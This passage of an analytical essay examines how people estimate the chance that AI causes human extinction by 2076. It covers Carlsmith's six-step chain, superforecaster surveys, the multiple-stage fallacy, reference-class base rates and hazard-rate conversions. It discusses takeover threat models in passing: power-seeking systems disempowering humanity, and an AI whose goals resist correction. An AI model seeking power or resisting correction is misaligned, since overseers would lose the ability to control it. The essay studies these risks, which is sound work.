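In 2022 and 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six steps to 21 superforecasters. The forecasters first gave their probabilities individually, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their final revisions in May 2023. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. When asked for the probability that all six steps would come true by 2070, they gave a median of 1%.

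The next table shows how likely each chain makes it that the argument gets as far as a given step.

| All steps up to and including | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' medians, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would want to build APS systems and find them hard to align. They nearly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion dollars' worth of damage. They differed mainly over what happens next, because they thought humanity would almost always recover from such failures. They were also much less sure that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is partly a question of values. Someone estimating extinction can replace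 that last step with the chance that everyone dies.

Their other answers are harder to reconcile. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. This implies a risk of at least 40% × 6% = 2.4% by 2200, compared with 1% by 2070 from the six steps. Both can be right if more than half of the danger comes after 2070, which is possible if AGI arrives late. Their 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 is even harder to reconcile with their 40% chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, and AGI may be the more demanding of the two, but Carlsmith wondered whether that justified such a large gap.

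### Does multiplying push the result too low?

Several critics think chains like this one produce numbers that are too small. They call the error the multiple-stage fallacy, and it has two main causes.

One reason the product can be too small is that people forget how much the steps have in common. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI is easy to control and a 10% chance that it is hard to control. She gives each of three steps (alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment) a 10% chance in the easy case and an 80% chance in the hard case. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 17% chance, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.5%. The correct answer is about ten times as large, because the steps have to be multiplied within each case before averaging, which gives 90% × 0.1% + 10% × 51.2% = 5.2%.

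Her mistake was to use 17% for every step. If alignment turns out to be difficult, she is probably in the hard case, and her estimate for high-impact failures should rise to 43%. If those failures also happen, her estimate for disempowerment should be 71%. The correct calculation is 17% × 43% × 71%.

The same question arises about Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment. That figure assumes that alignment has proved difficult, which he had given a one in a thousand chance, and that misaligned systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who saw this happen would have reason to doubt much of what had made them so confident. Thorstad may have allowed for that and still thought recovery very likely, but we can't tell from the number alone.

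The other source is reluctance to give very high probabilities. If each of six steps should get 95%, the product is 74%. Someone who finds 95% overconfident and writes 80% for each step gets 26%, and splitting the argument into more steps would lower the result further. However, people may be just as reluctant to give very low probabilities, which would make the product too high.

This reluctance explains little of Thorstad's result. If his four highest answers were all 100%, his product would still be 0.1% × 0.5%, or 1 in 200,000. His estimate is tiny because his other two answers are tiny, so a critic has to dispute those two.

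One way to look for the multiple-stage fallacy is to multiply a person's estimates for each step and compare the product with the overall probability they give directly. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for an overall probability and for estimates of steps similar to Carlsmith's. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised when his own estimates for the steps produced 0.4%, and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who raised the fallacy in his review, gave an overall probability well above his product.

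| Who | Product of the steps | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| 42 respondents (Bates), average answers, if AGI is invented | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | about 2% |
| Superforecasters, median answers | 0.2% | 1% |

The product is lower than the overall figure in all four rows, and in the two rows with small products the overall figure is about five times as high. These are only four cases, and the comparison is rough. The superforecasters' medians for single steps may come from different people, so they need not multiply to the median overall answer. The overall figure is also not necessarily better, since it may be a first impression that the steps ought to correct.

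Carlsmith replies, in part, that a direct guess can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events really do require a long series of conditions. He also rewrote his argument with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the longer version's answer and chose figures to agree with it, and he did not think it did much to remove the bias.

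### Is it survival that needs many things to go right?

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that Carlsmith's 5% was far too low. His own quick version had three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's chain makes catastrophe depend on six conditions, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Soares thought Carlsmith had this backwards, and that survival required many things to go right.

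The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related point in his review. Readers who go through the six steps tend to think about whether one particular AI system would take over. But the world is safe only if nobody releases such a system, which gets harder to ensure as the number of developers grows. Lifland's own figures for the six steps multiply to 30%.

If ten developers each have a 99.5% chance of avoiding a serious failure in any given year, the chance that all ten avoid one every year for twenty years is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. At least one failure is therefore more likely than not, even though each developer looks very safe.

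This calculation can also mislead, because it treats the 200 chances as independent. If developers learn from one another's mistakes or use the same safety methods, the chance of at least one failure may be much lower. A serious failure also needn't end in disaster, as the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment shows. Treating linked steps as independent can make the risk look too small when the steps lead to catastrophe and too large when they lead to survival.

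Logically, the two ways of asking must give the same answer, since the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 100%. Carlsmith also wrote his steps in a positive form and got about 95% for avoiding this kind of catastrophe. In reply to Lifland, he agreed that it was important to ask whether the world could reach a state in which nobody used dangerous systems. But he thought that asking about a good future in general would be too broad, because it would bring in misuse and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland's version is still a useful check for someone with a near-zero estimate. A person who gives one in a million should be willing to say that, in 999,999 cases out of a million, either no developer releases a system that could take over or people stop every one that tries.

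### Routes the steps leave out

Multiplying a chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to disaster. Even for AI systems that seek power, Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound, since a disaster could happen without all six steps. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release a dangerous system by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out misuse by humans and disasters from misaligned systems that don't seek power. Lifland, who considered other routes, raised his 30% to between 35% and 40% for existential catastrophes of any kind involving AI.

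Additions of this size matter little to a 5% estimate, but they can greatly change a tiny one. Suppose Joel accepts Thorstad's 0.00002%, but "AGI causes extinction" also includes a war that AGI brings about and a pathogen that someone designs with its help. If he assigns these a combined probability of only 0.01%, his total is about 500 times the chain's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from routes outside the chain. He also has to subtract the futures in which humans lose power but survive, but this can't reduce his total much because the chain contributes so little to it. He would need a separate adjustment for the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken.

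### What uncertainty about each step does

The critics discussed so far think that multiplying many steps makes the risk look too small, but Bates argues that people who multiply their best guesses overestimate the risk, because they ignore how uncertain they are about each step. Bates's essay borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to study why humans see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one of the 42 survey answers at random for each step, multiplies the picks together, and repeats this 5,000 times.

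In about half of these simulated worlds the risk was below 3%, and in about 5% of them it was 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%. Bates took this as the headline estimate, in contrast to the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the average answers. (To get a geometric mean, one multiplies all the values and takes the root, so a few very small values can pull it down a long way.)

So many worlds are low-risk because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves it at 1.3%. The product is large only if every answer is fairly high.

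This is right, but it doesn't lower the mean. Suppose a chain has two independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely combinations give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, and the geometric mean is 9%. The ordinary mean is 25%, which is also the product of the two steps' averages, 50% × 50%. The mean of the product always equals the product of the means when the steps vary independently, however wide the uncertainty. If high answers on one step tend to go with high answers on the next, the mean is higher, as in Marta's example. Bates's simulation picks each step's answer from a different respondent, which removes any such links in the original answers.

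A person's credence that the disaster will happen should be the ordinary mean. If we drew one of the four combinations at random many times and let events take their course each time, the disaster would happen in 25% of cases, not 9%. Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and considers the spread of results more important than any single figure. The spread shows that more research into the steps could be valuable, since learning that alignment is easy, for example, would greatly lower the estimate.

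The survey was also unsuited to measuring very small probabilities. Before running the simulation, Bates changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%, assuming that nobody had meant to express complete certainty. If a respondent thought a step had a one-in-a-million chance and rounded it to zero, the simulation would have used 1%, which is 10,000 times their actual estimate.

Some people may answer "basically zero" because they are giving the most likely level of risk rather than the average level, a distinction Bates draws. Suppose Joel is 90% sure that the danger is imaginary, but thinks that if he is wrong the chance of extinction is 5%. He can truthfully say there is probably no risk, but his credence in extinction is 10% × 5%, or 1 in 200, which is five times too high to count as near zero.

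## Can past frequencies justify a very small estimate?

Joel could arrive at a tiny number without multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. He could look for past cases that resemble the arrival of AGI, calculate how often they ended in extinction, and start from that frequency. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class and the frequency a base rate. According to the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, most competitive forecasters begin this way because checking history guards against vivid stories that are too specific to be probable.

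### One extinction per million years

In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024), Vasco Grilo describes a bet with Colbourn, who put the chance of doom once AGI exists at about 90%. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn agreed to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo guessed that the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million.

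He starts with the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which suggests a yearly extinction risk of about one in a million. (A species doesn't age as an animal does, so its risk need not rise over time.) He then divides by ten for AI, because humans currently have tight control of its development. If that yearly risk stayed constant for fifty years, it would add up to about 1 in 200,000.

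Only the million years in Grilo's estimate come from a count. The factor of ten is his judgement, and people's control over the AI of 2024 may be weak evidence of their control over AGI. He also gave a 0.1% chance that the world economy would grow by 30% in a single year by 2027, and a 0.01% chance of extinction if it did. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10 million, but he picked them to be consistent with that figure, so they don't support it independently.

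Grilo thinks humans are safer than a typical mammal. They live all over the globe, and he considers them unlikely to die out from climate change or competition with other species, the usual causes of mammal extinctions. But many people fear that AGI would be much like a more capable competing species, so it is odd to set aside extinctions caused by competition. Colbourn objected that there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years, and thought the fate of the less intelligent human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* might be a better guide.

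A background extinction rate can also be badly wrong when a new species changes the conditions. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* compares the background rate with a scenario in which the vertebrates closest to extinction all disappear by 2050. The background rate predicts 9 extinctions between 1900 and 2050 among the 29,400 species considered. The scenario has 1,058, which is 117 times as many, and about 543 of them had already happened. Anyone who had applied the background rate to these animals in 1900 would have been far too optimistic, because it didn't account for what humans were going to do.

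### What humanity's survival rules out

Humanity's own age gives a more direct limit on natural risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked which yearly risks are too high to fit with how long humans have already survived. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

P(survival to t) = e^(−μt)

With a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, a species would last 200,000 years only about 10% of the time. With a risk of 1 in 14,000, it would do so about once in a million times. The longer the record, the lower the risks it rules out:

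| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of such a record | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years, counting older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true natural risk could be far lower. The 10% is the probability that humans would have survived this long if the risk were exactly the figure shown, not the probability that the risk is higher than that figure.

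Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the limits with other evidence. Estimates of the mammal extinction rate from fossils go as high as 1.8 per million species-years, and the typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Both imply yearly extinction risks well below the limit of 1 in 14,000. The frequencies of very large asteroid impacts and of mass extinctions are also well below it. There have been about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

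The most cautious limit, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, comes to about 1 in 280 over fifty years, which is not close to zero. The limit of 1 in 870,000 comes to about 1 in 17,000. More importantly, the limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. They also warn against dismissing AGI, since a century ago nuclear weapons would have seemed an extremely implausible cause of extinction.

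Even the danger from natural hazards may have changed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the survival record does not reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. Unlike early human bands, many people now depend on power grids and imported food.

### Nobody can observe their own extinction

Survival is also difficult to use as evidence because, whatever the true risk was, only people whose ancestors survived can examine the record. A long history might therefore mean that the risk was low, or that humans were lucky.

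Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They modelled the time a species needs before it can study its own past as independent of the time until it dies out. Suppose a species typically lasts only 1,000 years, while science typically takes a million years to appear. A few species will still develop science, but most of them will do it after about 1,000 years, because few last any longer, so they will have only a short past to study. Humans have a past of at least 200,000 years, which is still evidence against a high risk. If science can arise by chance at any time, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however long science usually takes to appear.

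The bias becomes severe if science can appear only after a long and nearly fixed time, because then every species able to ask the question has a long history. The researchers find such a fixed delay implausible. Art and advanced tools existed in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing doesn't look fixed.

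Reasoning about observers can also produce a much higher number. The doomsday argument holds that if humanity had an enormous future, a person picked at random from everyone who will ever live would probably be born much later than now. Being alive this early is therefore evidence of a shorter future. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to conclude that the risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2% per year, which is 2,000 times Grilo's starting rate. That figure covers all causes, and it depends on treating oneself as a random member of a group that includes people not yet born, an assumption many philosophers reject. It is of little help in estimating the risk from AGI, but it shows that reasoning about observers does not always make extinction look unlikely.

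### Five reference classes for superhuman AGI

Freitas-Groff made a fuller attempt to use past cases in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collecting frequencies from several reference classes and using them to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI causes extinction. His fifty-year figures cover the first fifty years after such a system appears. Someone estimating the risk between now and 2076 would also have to allow for the chance that it arrives late or never.

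| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly arrived, more capable species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that could have seemed to threaten extinction | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

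The arithmetic mean falls by a factor of more than 1,200 from the top row to the bottom row. Averaged over all the classes, the risk is 3.75% by the arithmetic mean and 0.032% by the geometric mean, so the type of average alone determines whether the credence is near zero. If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide, a person's credence should be the arithmetic mean, for the same reason as with Bates's simulated worlds.

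The weights are partly Freitas-Groff's own judgement. He starts with equal weights for all the estimates, then gives less to those that largely repeat one another and more to those he finds convincing. He gives the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, followed by other proposed causes of extinction. He invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet.

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he also replaces each zero with the next lowest value in the set, and each value of exactly 100% with the next highest. With the values 0, 0.01% and 1%, for example, the zero becomes 0.01% and the geometric mean becomes about 0.05%.

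In the class of AI incidents, the result depends largely on the number that replaces the zeros. Freitas-Groff fitted twelve statistical curves to the numbers of people harmed in past incidents and extended them to 8 billion deaths. Nine gave a yearly chance of zero. The other three used a Pareto distribution, which makes extreme events much more likely, and the lowest gave about 1 in 43,000. When he replaced the nine zeros with that number, the geometric mean was higher than the arithmetic mean, which is possible only because the two means used different values. He warns that none of the curves fitted the data properly and regards this class as uninformative about extinction.

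The figure for inventions depends on a different assumption. No invention has caused human extinction, but a record of zero in a small number of cases doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that starts from an even chance and lowers the estimate with each harmless case:

estimated risk = 1 / (2 + 2 × number of past cases)

The formula gives 5% when applied to nine harmless categories of invention. Counting inventions individually can lower the estimate to about 0.6%. An estimate of one in a million would require a record of about 500,000 threatening inventions that turned out harmless. The formula's estimates are high because the record is short, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating them as upper limits. The observation problem applies here too, since anyone who counts past inventions will find that none of them killed everybody.

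By contrast, Freitas-Groff expects his lowest class, other proposed causes of extinction, to give too low a number for AGI, because a system that pursues goals could hunt down survivors in a way an asteroid can't. The class includes asteroids, bioterrorism and the collapse of the vacuum of space, for which one upper limit on the yearly chance is 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰. Adding more far-fetched dangers would lower the class's average without making AGI any safer.

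### How much depends on the choice of class

Within one class, small changes of definition have large effects on the estimate, even when the fossil evidence is the same. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so the starting figure is 50% if humans are the only species that counts as "superintelligent". Freitas-Groff knows of no other ape or primate that caused such extinctions, so he also calculates the figure with all eight species of great ape counted, which gives 6.25%, and with all of the roughly 450 species of primate counted, which gives 0.11%. The human-caused extinctions took thousands of years, so he must also decide how fast AGI would act. He gives equal weight to the possibilities that AGI would do as much in fifty years and that it would do almost nothing.

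Writers have drawn quite different conclusions about AI from the fossil record. *Things usually end slowly* argues from past extinctions and the collapse of civilisations that disasters of this kind normally take a very long time. Its author thinks the argument's most likely mistake is using the wrong reference classes. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* draws a more worrying lesson from past extinctions, as its title suggests.

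Records of war show a similar problem with rare events. *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors* discusses an estimate by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who extended a curve fitted to past wars and found a 3 in 10,000 chance that any given war would kill at least 8 billion people. Grilo used yearly war deaths as a share of the world's population and estimated a yearly extinction risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, a figure he repeats in a comment on *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Even if a new war began only once a century, Braumoeller's figure would imply a yearly risk tens of millions of times as high as Grilo's. No war has come close to killing 8 billion people, so the data can't show which curve is right for wars that large. A critic in the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors* added that about a third of the wars in the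 data were before 1900, when a war on the scale of the Second World War wasn't possible.

A very small estimate is hard to justify by reference classes alone, because they support such a wide range of answers. Freitas-Groff concludes that they are compatible with anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. He still finds them useful because they show which comparison a person must rely on to get a given answer. Suppose Joel is 99% sure that the best guide is the class of other proposed causes, with its mean of 0.00539%, and gives the remaining 1% to the class of newly arrived species. His estimate will be about 1 in 1,400, and almost all of it will come from the class to which he gave 1%.

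Steinhardt answers the objection that the present is too different from the past by examining what is new. He argues that technology as such can't raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of the size he studied. But past catastrophes and extinctions often involved something that copied itself, such as a disease, or a group that could coordinate, such as human hunters, and AI can do both. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI to a base rate of 5% for an event that kills a tenth of humanity within the next 25 years. Like Grilo's division by ten, this addition is a judgement, and it concerns a much less extreme outcome than extinction.

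### When should evidence change the starting rate?

A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why anyone should move far from a low starting rate before something has gone wrong. Grilo says he is open to a much higher estimate but wants stronger evidence first, such as an AI catastrophe that killed a million people in one year, or a quantitative model that used real data and gave a high risk of extinction.

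How much such a disaster should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the disaster is if AGI goes on to kill everyone than if it doesn't. If Joel starts from 1 in 20,000 and considers the disaster 100 times as likely if AGI goes on to kill everyone, he should raise his estimate to about 1 in 200. But if he had started from Grilo's rate for war, the same disaster would leave him at about 1 in 3 billion over fifty years. A critic of Grilo's estimates objected that people with starting points this low would need unreasonably strong evidence to change their minds. Grilo replied that he doesn't use such low starting points as his best guess, and agreed that a yearly figure as low as 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ would make no sense for AI.

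The lack of a large AI disaster so far is also evidence of safety, but only to the extent that we would expect one by now if AGI were going to be dangerous. If today's systems are too weak to kill a million people, the fact that they haven't done so is not evidence that stronger systems would be safe. Smaller losses also do not always come before larger ones. Freitas-Groff notes that humans seem to have wiped out between 62% and 80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside them for much longer. Before people reached the Americas, the number of animals killed there by humans was zero, despite the extinctions that followed.

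## How does an estimate for one period become an estimate for fifty years?

Past frequencies usually come as yearly rates, forecasters mostly give figures for 2050 or 2100, and Evan Hubinger spoke of the next decade. Turning any of these into an estimate for the fifty years to December 2076 requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time, and that assumption alone can change the answer by a factor of ten.

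### A constant yearly risk

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, and the chance of surviving fifty is that number multiplied by itself fifty times. The chance of extinction within fifty years is whatever remains:

P(50) = 1 − (1 − h)^50

A rate of one in a million per year, which comes from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, gives a fifty-year chance of 0.005%, or about 1 in 20,000. For rates this small, multiplying the annual rate by fifty gives almost the same result as the exact formula, 1 − (1 − annual rate)^50. For larger rates, multiplying gives too high a figure because it ignores the fact that extinction can happen only once. At 1% per year, multiplying gives 50%, while the formula gives 39.5%.

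The formula can also convert a fifty-year estimate into an annual one. Marta's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over fifty years is about 1 in 50,000 per year, and Joel's estimate of 1 in 10 million over fifty years is about 1 in 500 million per year. If Marta had instead given 1 in 1,000 for the 74 years to the end of 2100, her fifty-year estimate at a constant rate would be about 1 in 1,500.

A constant rate suits asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth in 2070 as in 2030, but it can be badly wrong for AGI. If Hubinger's minimum of 10% for the next decade applied to each of the five decades, the risk over fifty years would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but his estimate doesn't commit him to a constant rate. Someone who expects AGI within ten years, and thinks the danger is concentrated around its arrival, might give 10% for the first decade and 1% for the other four together, for a total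 of 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 11%.

She could also reject the 41% because the decades are not independent. Suppose her 10% means that she is 90% sure AGI is easy to control and 10% sure it is uncontrollable and would kill everyone within a few years. If people are still alive after a decade with AGI, she has learned that it is controllable, so the later decades add almost nothing to her 10%.

People with very low estimates are more likely to make the opposite mistake. Present AI systems may be far too weak to kill everyone, so an estimate of one in a billion for 2027 could be reasonable. Multiplying it by fifty gives 1 in 20 million, which is right only if AI in 2070 will be no more dangerous than in 2027. The XPT's superforecasters did not assume this. Their median estimate was one in a million by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. At a constant rate, the 2100 figure would have been about 1 in 100,000,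 so their estimate was roughly 400 times as high.

### Arrival, conditional risk and the period of danger

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, accumulates for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk is concentrated during or just after a single event. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk. He expects the total risk to stop rising after that period, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent later ones.

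A changing hazard rate can represent both kinds. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, write the chance that humanity survives until time t as

M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

where m(s) is the hazard at moment s. The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period, and only the total affects the chance of surviving to the end. A fifty-year risk of 1 in 20,000 could therefore come from one in a million every year, or from 49 perfectly safe years and a single year with a risk of 1 in 20,000.

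Growiec and Prettner start their clock when AI takes over the world's main decisions. To cover a calendar period, an estimate also needs the chance that AGI arrives in time. A simple model for AGI has three parts:

- a(t), the probability that AGI first arrives in year t;
- r(t), the probability that it eventually causes extinction if it arrives in that year;
- d(k), the share of this danger that falls within k years of its arrival.

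The chance of extinction by year T is the sum of a(t) × r(t) × d(T − t) over all years t up to T.

For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2035, a 30% chance in 2055 and a 20% chance in 2075, and otherwise arrives after 2076 or never. If it arrives, it has a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, spread evenly over the next twenty years. For each of the first two dates, all twenty years have passed by 2076, so each contributes 30% × 0.5%, or 0.15%. For an arrival in 2075, only one of the twenty years has passed, so it contributes 20% × 0.5% ÷ 20, or 0.005%. The total chance of extinction by 2076 is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330.

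If the same danger is spread over a hundred years instead of twenty, only 41% of it falls before 2076 if AGI arrives in 2035, 21% if it arrives in 2055, and 1% if it arrives in 2075. The fifty-year estimate drops to 0.09%, which is a near-zero credence, even though AGI is just as likely to cause extinction eventually.

A long period of danger is plausible. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI whose goals suit people at first but which resists correction when circumstances change. It might run industries that emit a pollutant whose effects become apparent only decades later. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so they expected most of the danger after 2100. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 7%.

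Two people can agree on an estimate for the next fifty years for different reasons. In the table, Nadia expects AGI late and considers it dangerous, while Marta expects it sooner and considers it fairly safe. To keep the sums simple, we assume both think any extinction would follow soon after AGI arrives.

| | Marta | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives by 2076 | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that AGI arrives by 2126 | 90% | 90% |
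| Chance of extinction if it arrives | 0.2% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction by 2076 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of extinction by 2126 | 0.18% | 4.5% |

A survey that asked only about 2076 would record both answers as 1 in 1,000, but for 2126, Nadia's figure is 25 times Marta's. If Nadia gave a new fifty-year estimate every year, it would have to rise even without any news about AI, because each new period would include more of the years in which she expects AGI.

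Growiec and Prettner make a similar point with four probabilities. p₁ is the chance that AI able to automate all human work arrives within the period, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human well-being, and p₄ that, if they don't conflict at first, they can't be corrected later. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄). Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. Setting p₁ to 100%, p₂ and p₃ to 30%, and p₄ to 50% gives 20%. A longer period can raise the first result by making arrival more likely, to as much as 37.5% if arrival becomes certain, whereas the second result already assumes that the AI arrives.

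### Carrying the 2022 forecasts to 2076

The XPT's forecasters gave figures for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2076. The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume a constant annual risk between the two dates. The superforecasters' medians, 0.03% and 0.38%, then imply a risk of about 1 in 14,000 per year. Adding 26 years of this risk to the 2050 figure gives 0.2% by the end of 2076. The AI experts' medians of 1.1% and 3% give about 2%.

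These numbers are an illustration based on 2022 data, and no group of forecasters gave them. A constant rate after 2050 is also only one possibility. If the superforecasters expected nearly all the danger to come after 2076, their estimate of the total risk by then would be close to 0.03%. If they expected it in the 2050s and 2060s, the estimate would be close to 0.38%. If the total risk grew by the same percentage every year, it would be 0.11%. The superforecasters' median could therefore be above or below 1 in 1,000. The lowest possible value for the AI experts is 1.1%, well above that threshold.

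The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but 8 times for 2100. If the two groups had disagreed only about how dangerous AGI would be once it arrived, and both had expected the danger to follow immediately, the ratio would have been about the same for every date. The shrinking ratio suggests that they also disagreed about timing.

The tournament included a question about when AGI would arrive. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave median chances of 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Dividing a group's extinction figure by its arrival figure for the same date gives a rough measure of the extinction risk that group expected by then if AGI had arrived.

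| By the end of | Experts' extinction figure as a multiple of superforecasters' | Part due to arrival | Part due to danger after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 200 | 9 | 22 |
| 2050 | 37 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 2100 | 8 | 1.2 | 7 |

In each row, the first number is the product of the last two, apart from rounding. Disagreement about AGI's arrival accounts for a factor of nine in 2030 and for very little in 2100, when both groups thought AGI would probably exist. The other factor also shrinks, as we would expect if superforecasters expected a longer gap between AGI and disaster. The sevenfold difference that remains in 2100 is close to the sixfold difference between the two groups in the later survey, in which everyone assumed AGI by 2070.

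One weakness of this calculation is that only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, compared with 29 for extinction. Another is that AI could cause extinction without being AGI. The definition of AGI also makes a large difference. In the later survey, which defined AGI mainly by its ability to replace human labour, the median chance of AGI arriving by 2070 was only 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. On those figures, the two groups disagreed less about AGI's arrival than the table suggests for 2050, and more of their disagreement was about what AGI would do.

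The study by Rosenberg and colleagues also suggests that the delay after powerful AI arrives is important. The sceptics and the worried participants gave almost the same median chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, 90% and 88% respectively. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants' starting point was the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

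For existential catastrophe by 2100, the median estimate was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% in the other group. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. Because Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the period and the outcome, we can't attribute the smaller gap to the longer period alone. Still, a sceptic who gives 0.12% for this century and 30% for the millennium doesn't think AI is harmless, though a listener who heard only the first number could easily get that impression.

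### Do people take the period into account?

All these conversions assume that people chose their numbers with a particular end date in mind. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years and within fifty. It estimated that 9% of the public thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The share who chose "not at all likely" was 66% for ten years and 46% for fifty.

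So people do give higher answers for the longer period, as they should. Because they answered in words, it is hard to tell whether the increase is the right size. If the risk per year is constant, a person who gives 0.01% for ten years should give about 0.05% for fifty, and could reasonably call both "not at all likely". Asking about both periods also reminds people that the longer one should carry more risk.

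An earlier YouGov poll gave no end date, and 44% of respondents called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities suggests that some respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. The answer options also differed, so we can't be confident that the missing date explains the whole gap between the polls.

Comparing separate groups is a better test, since nobody sees both questions. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned AI researchers to answer their extinction question with either no end date or a 100-year limit. The median was 5% in both groups, and the limit lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%.

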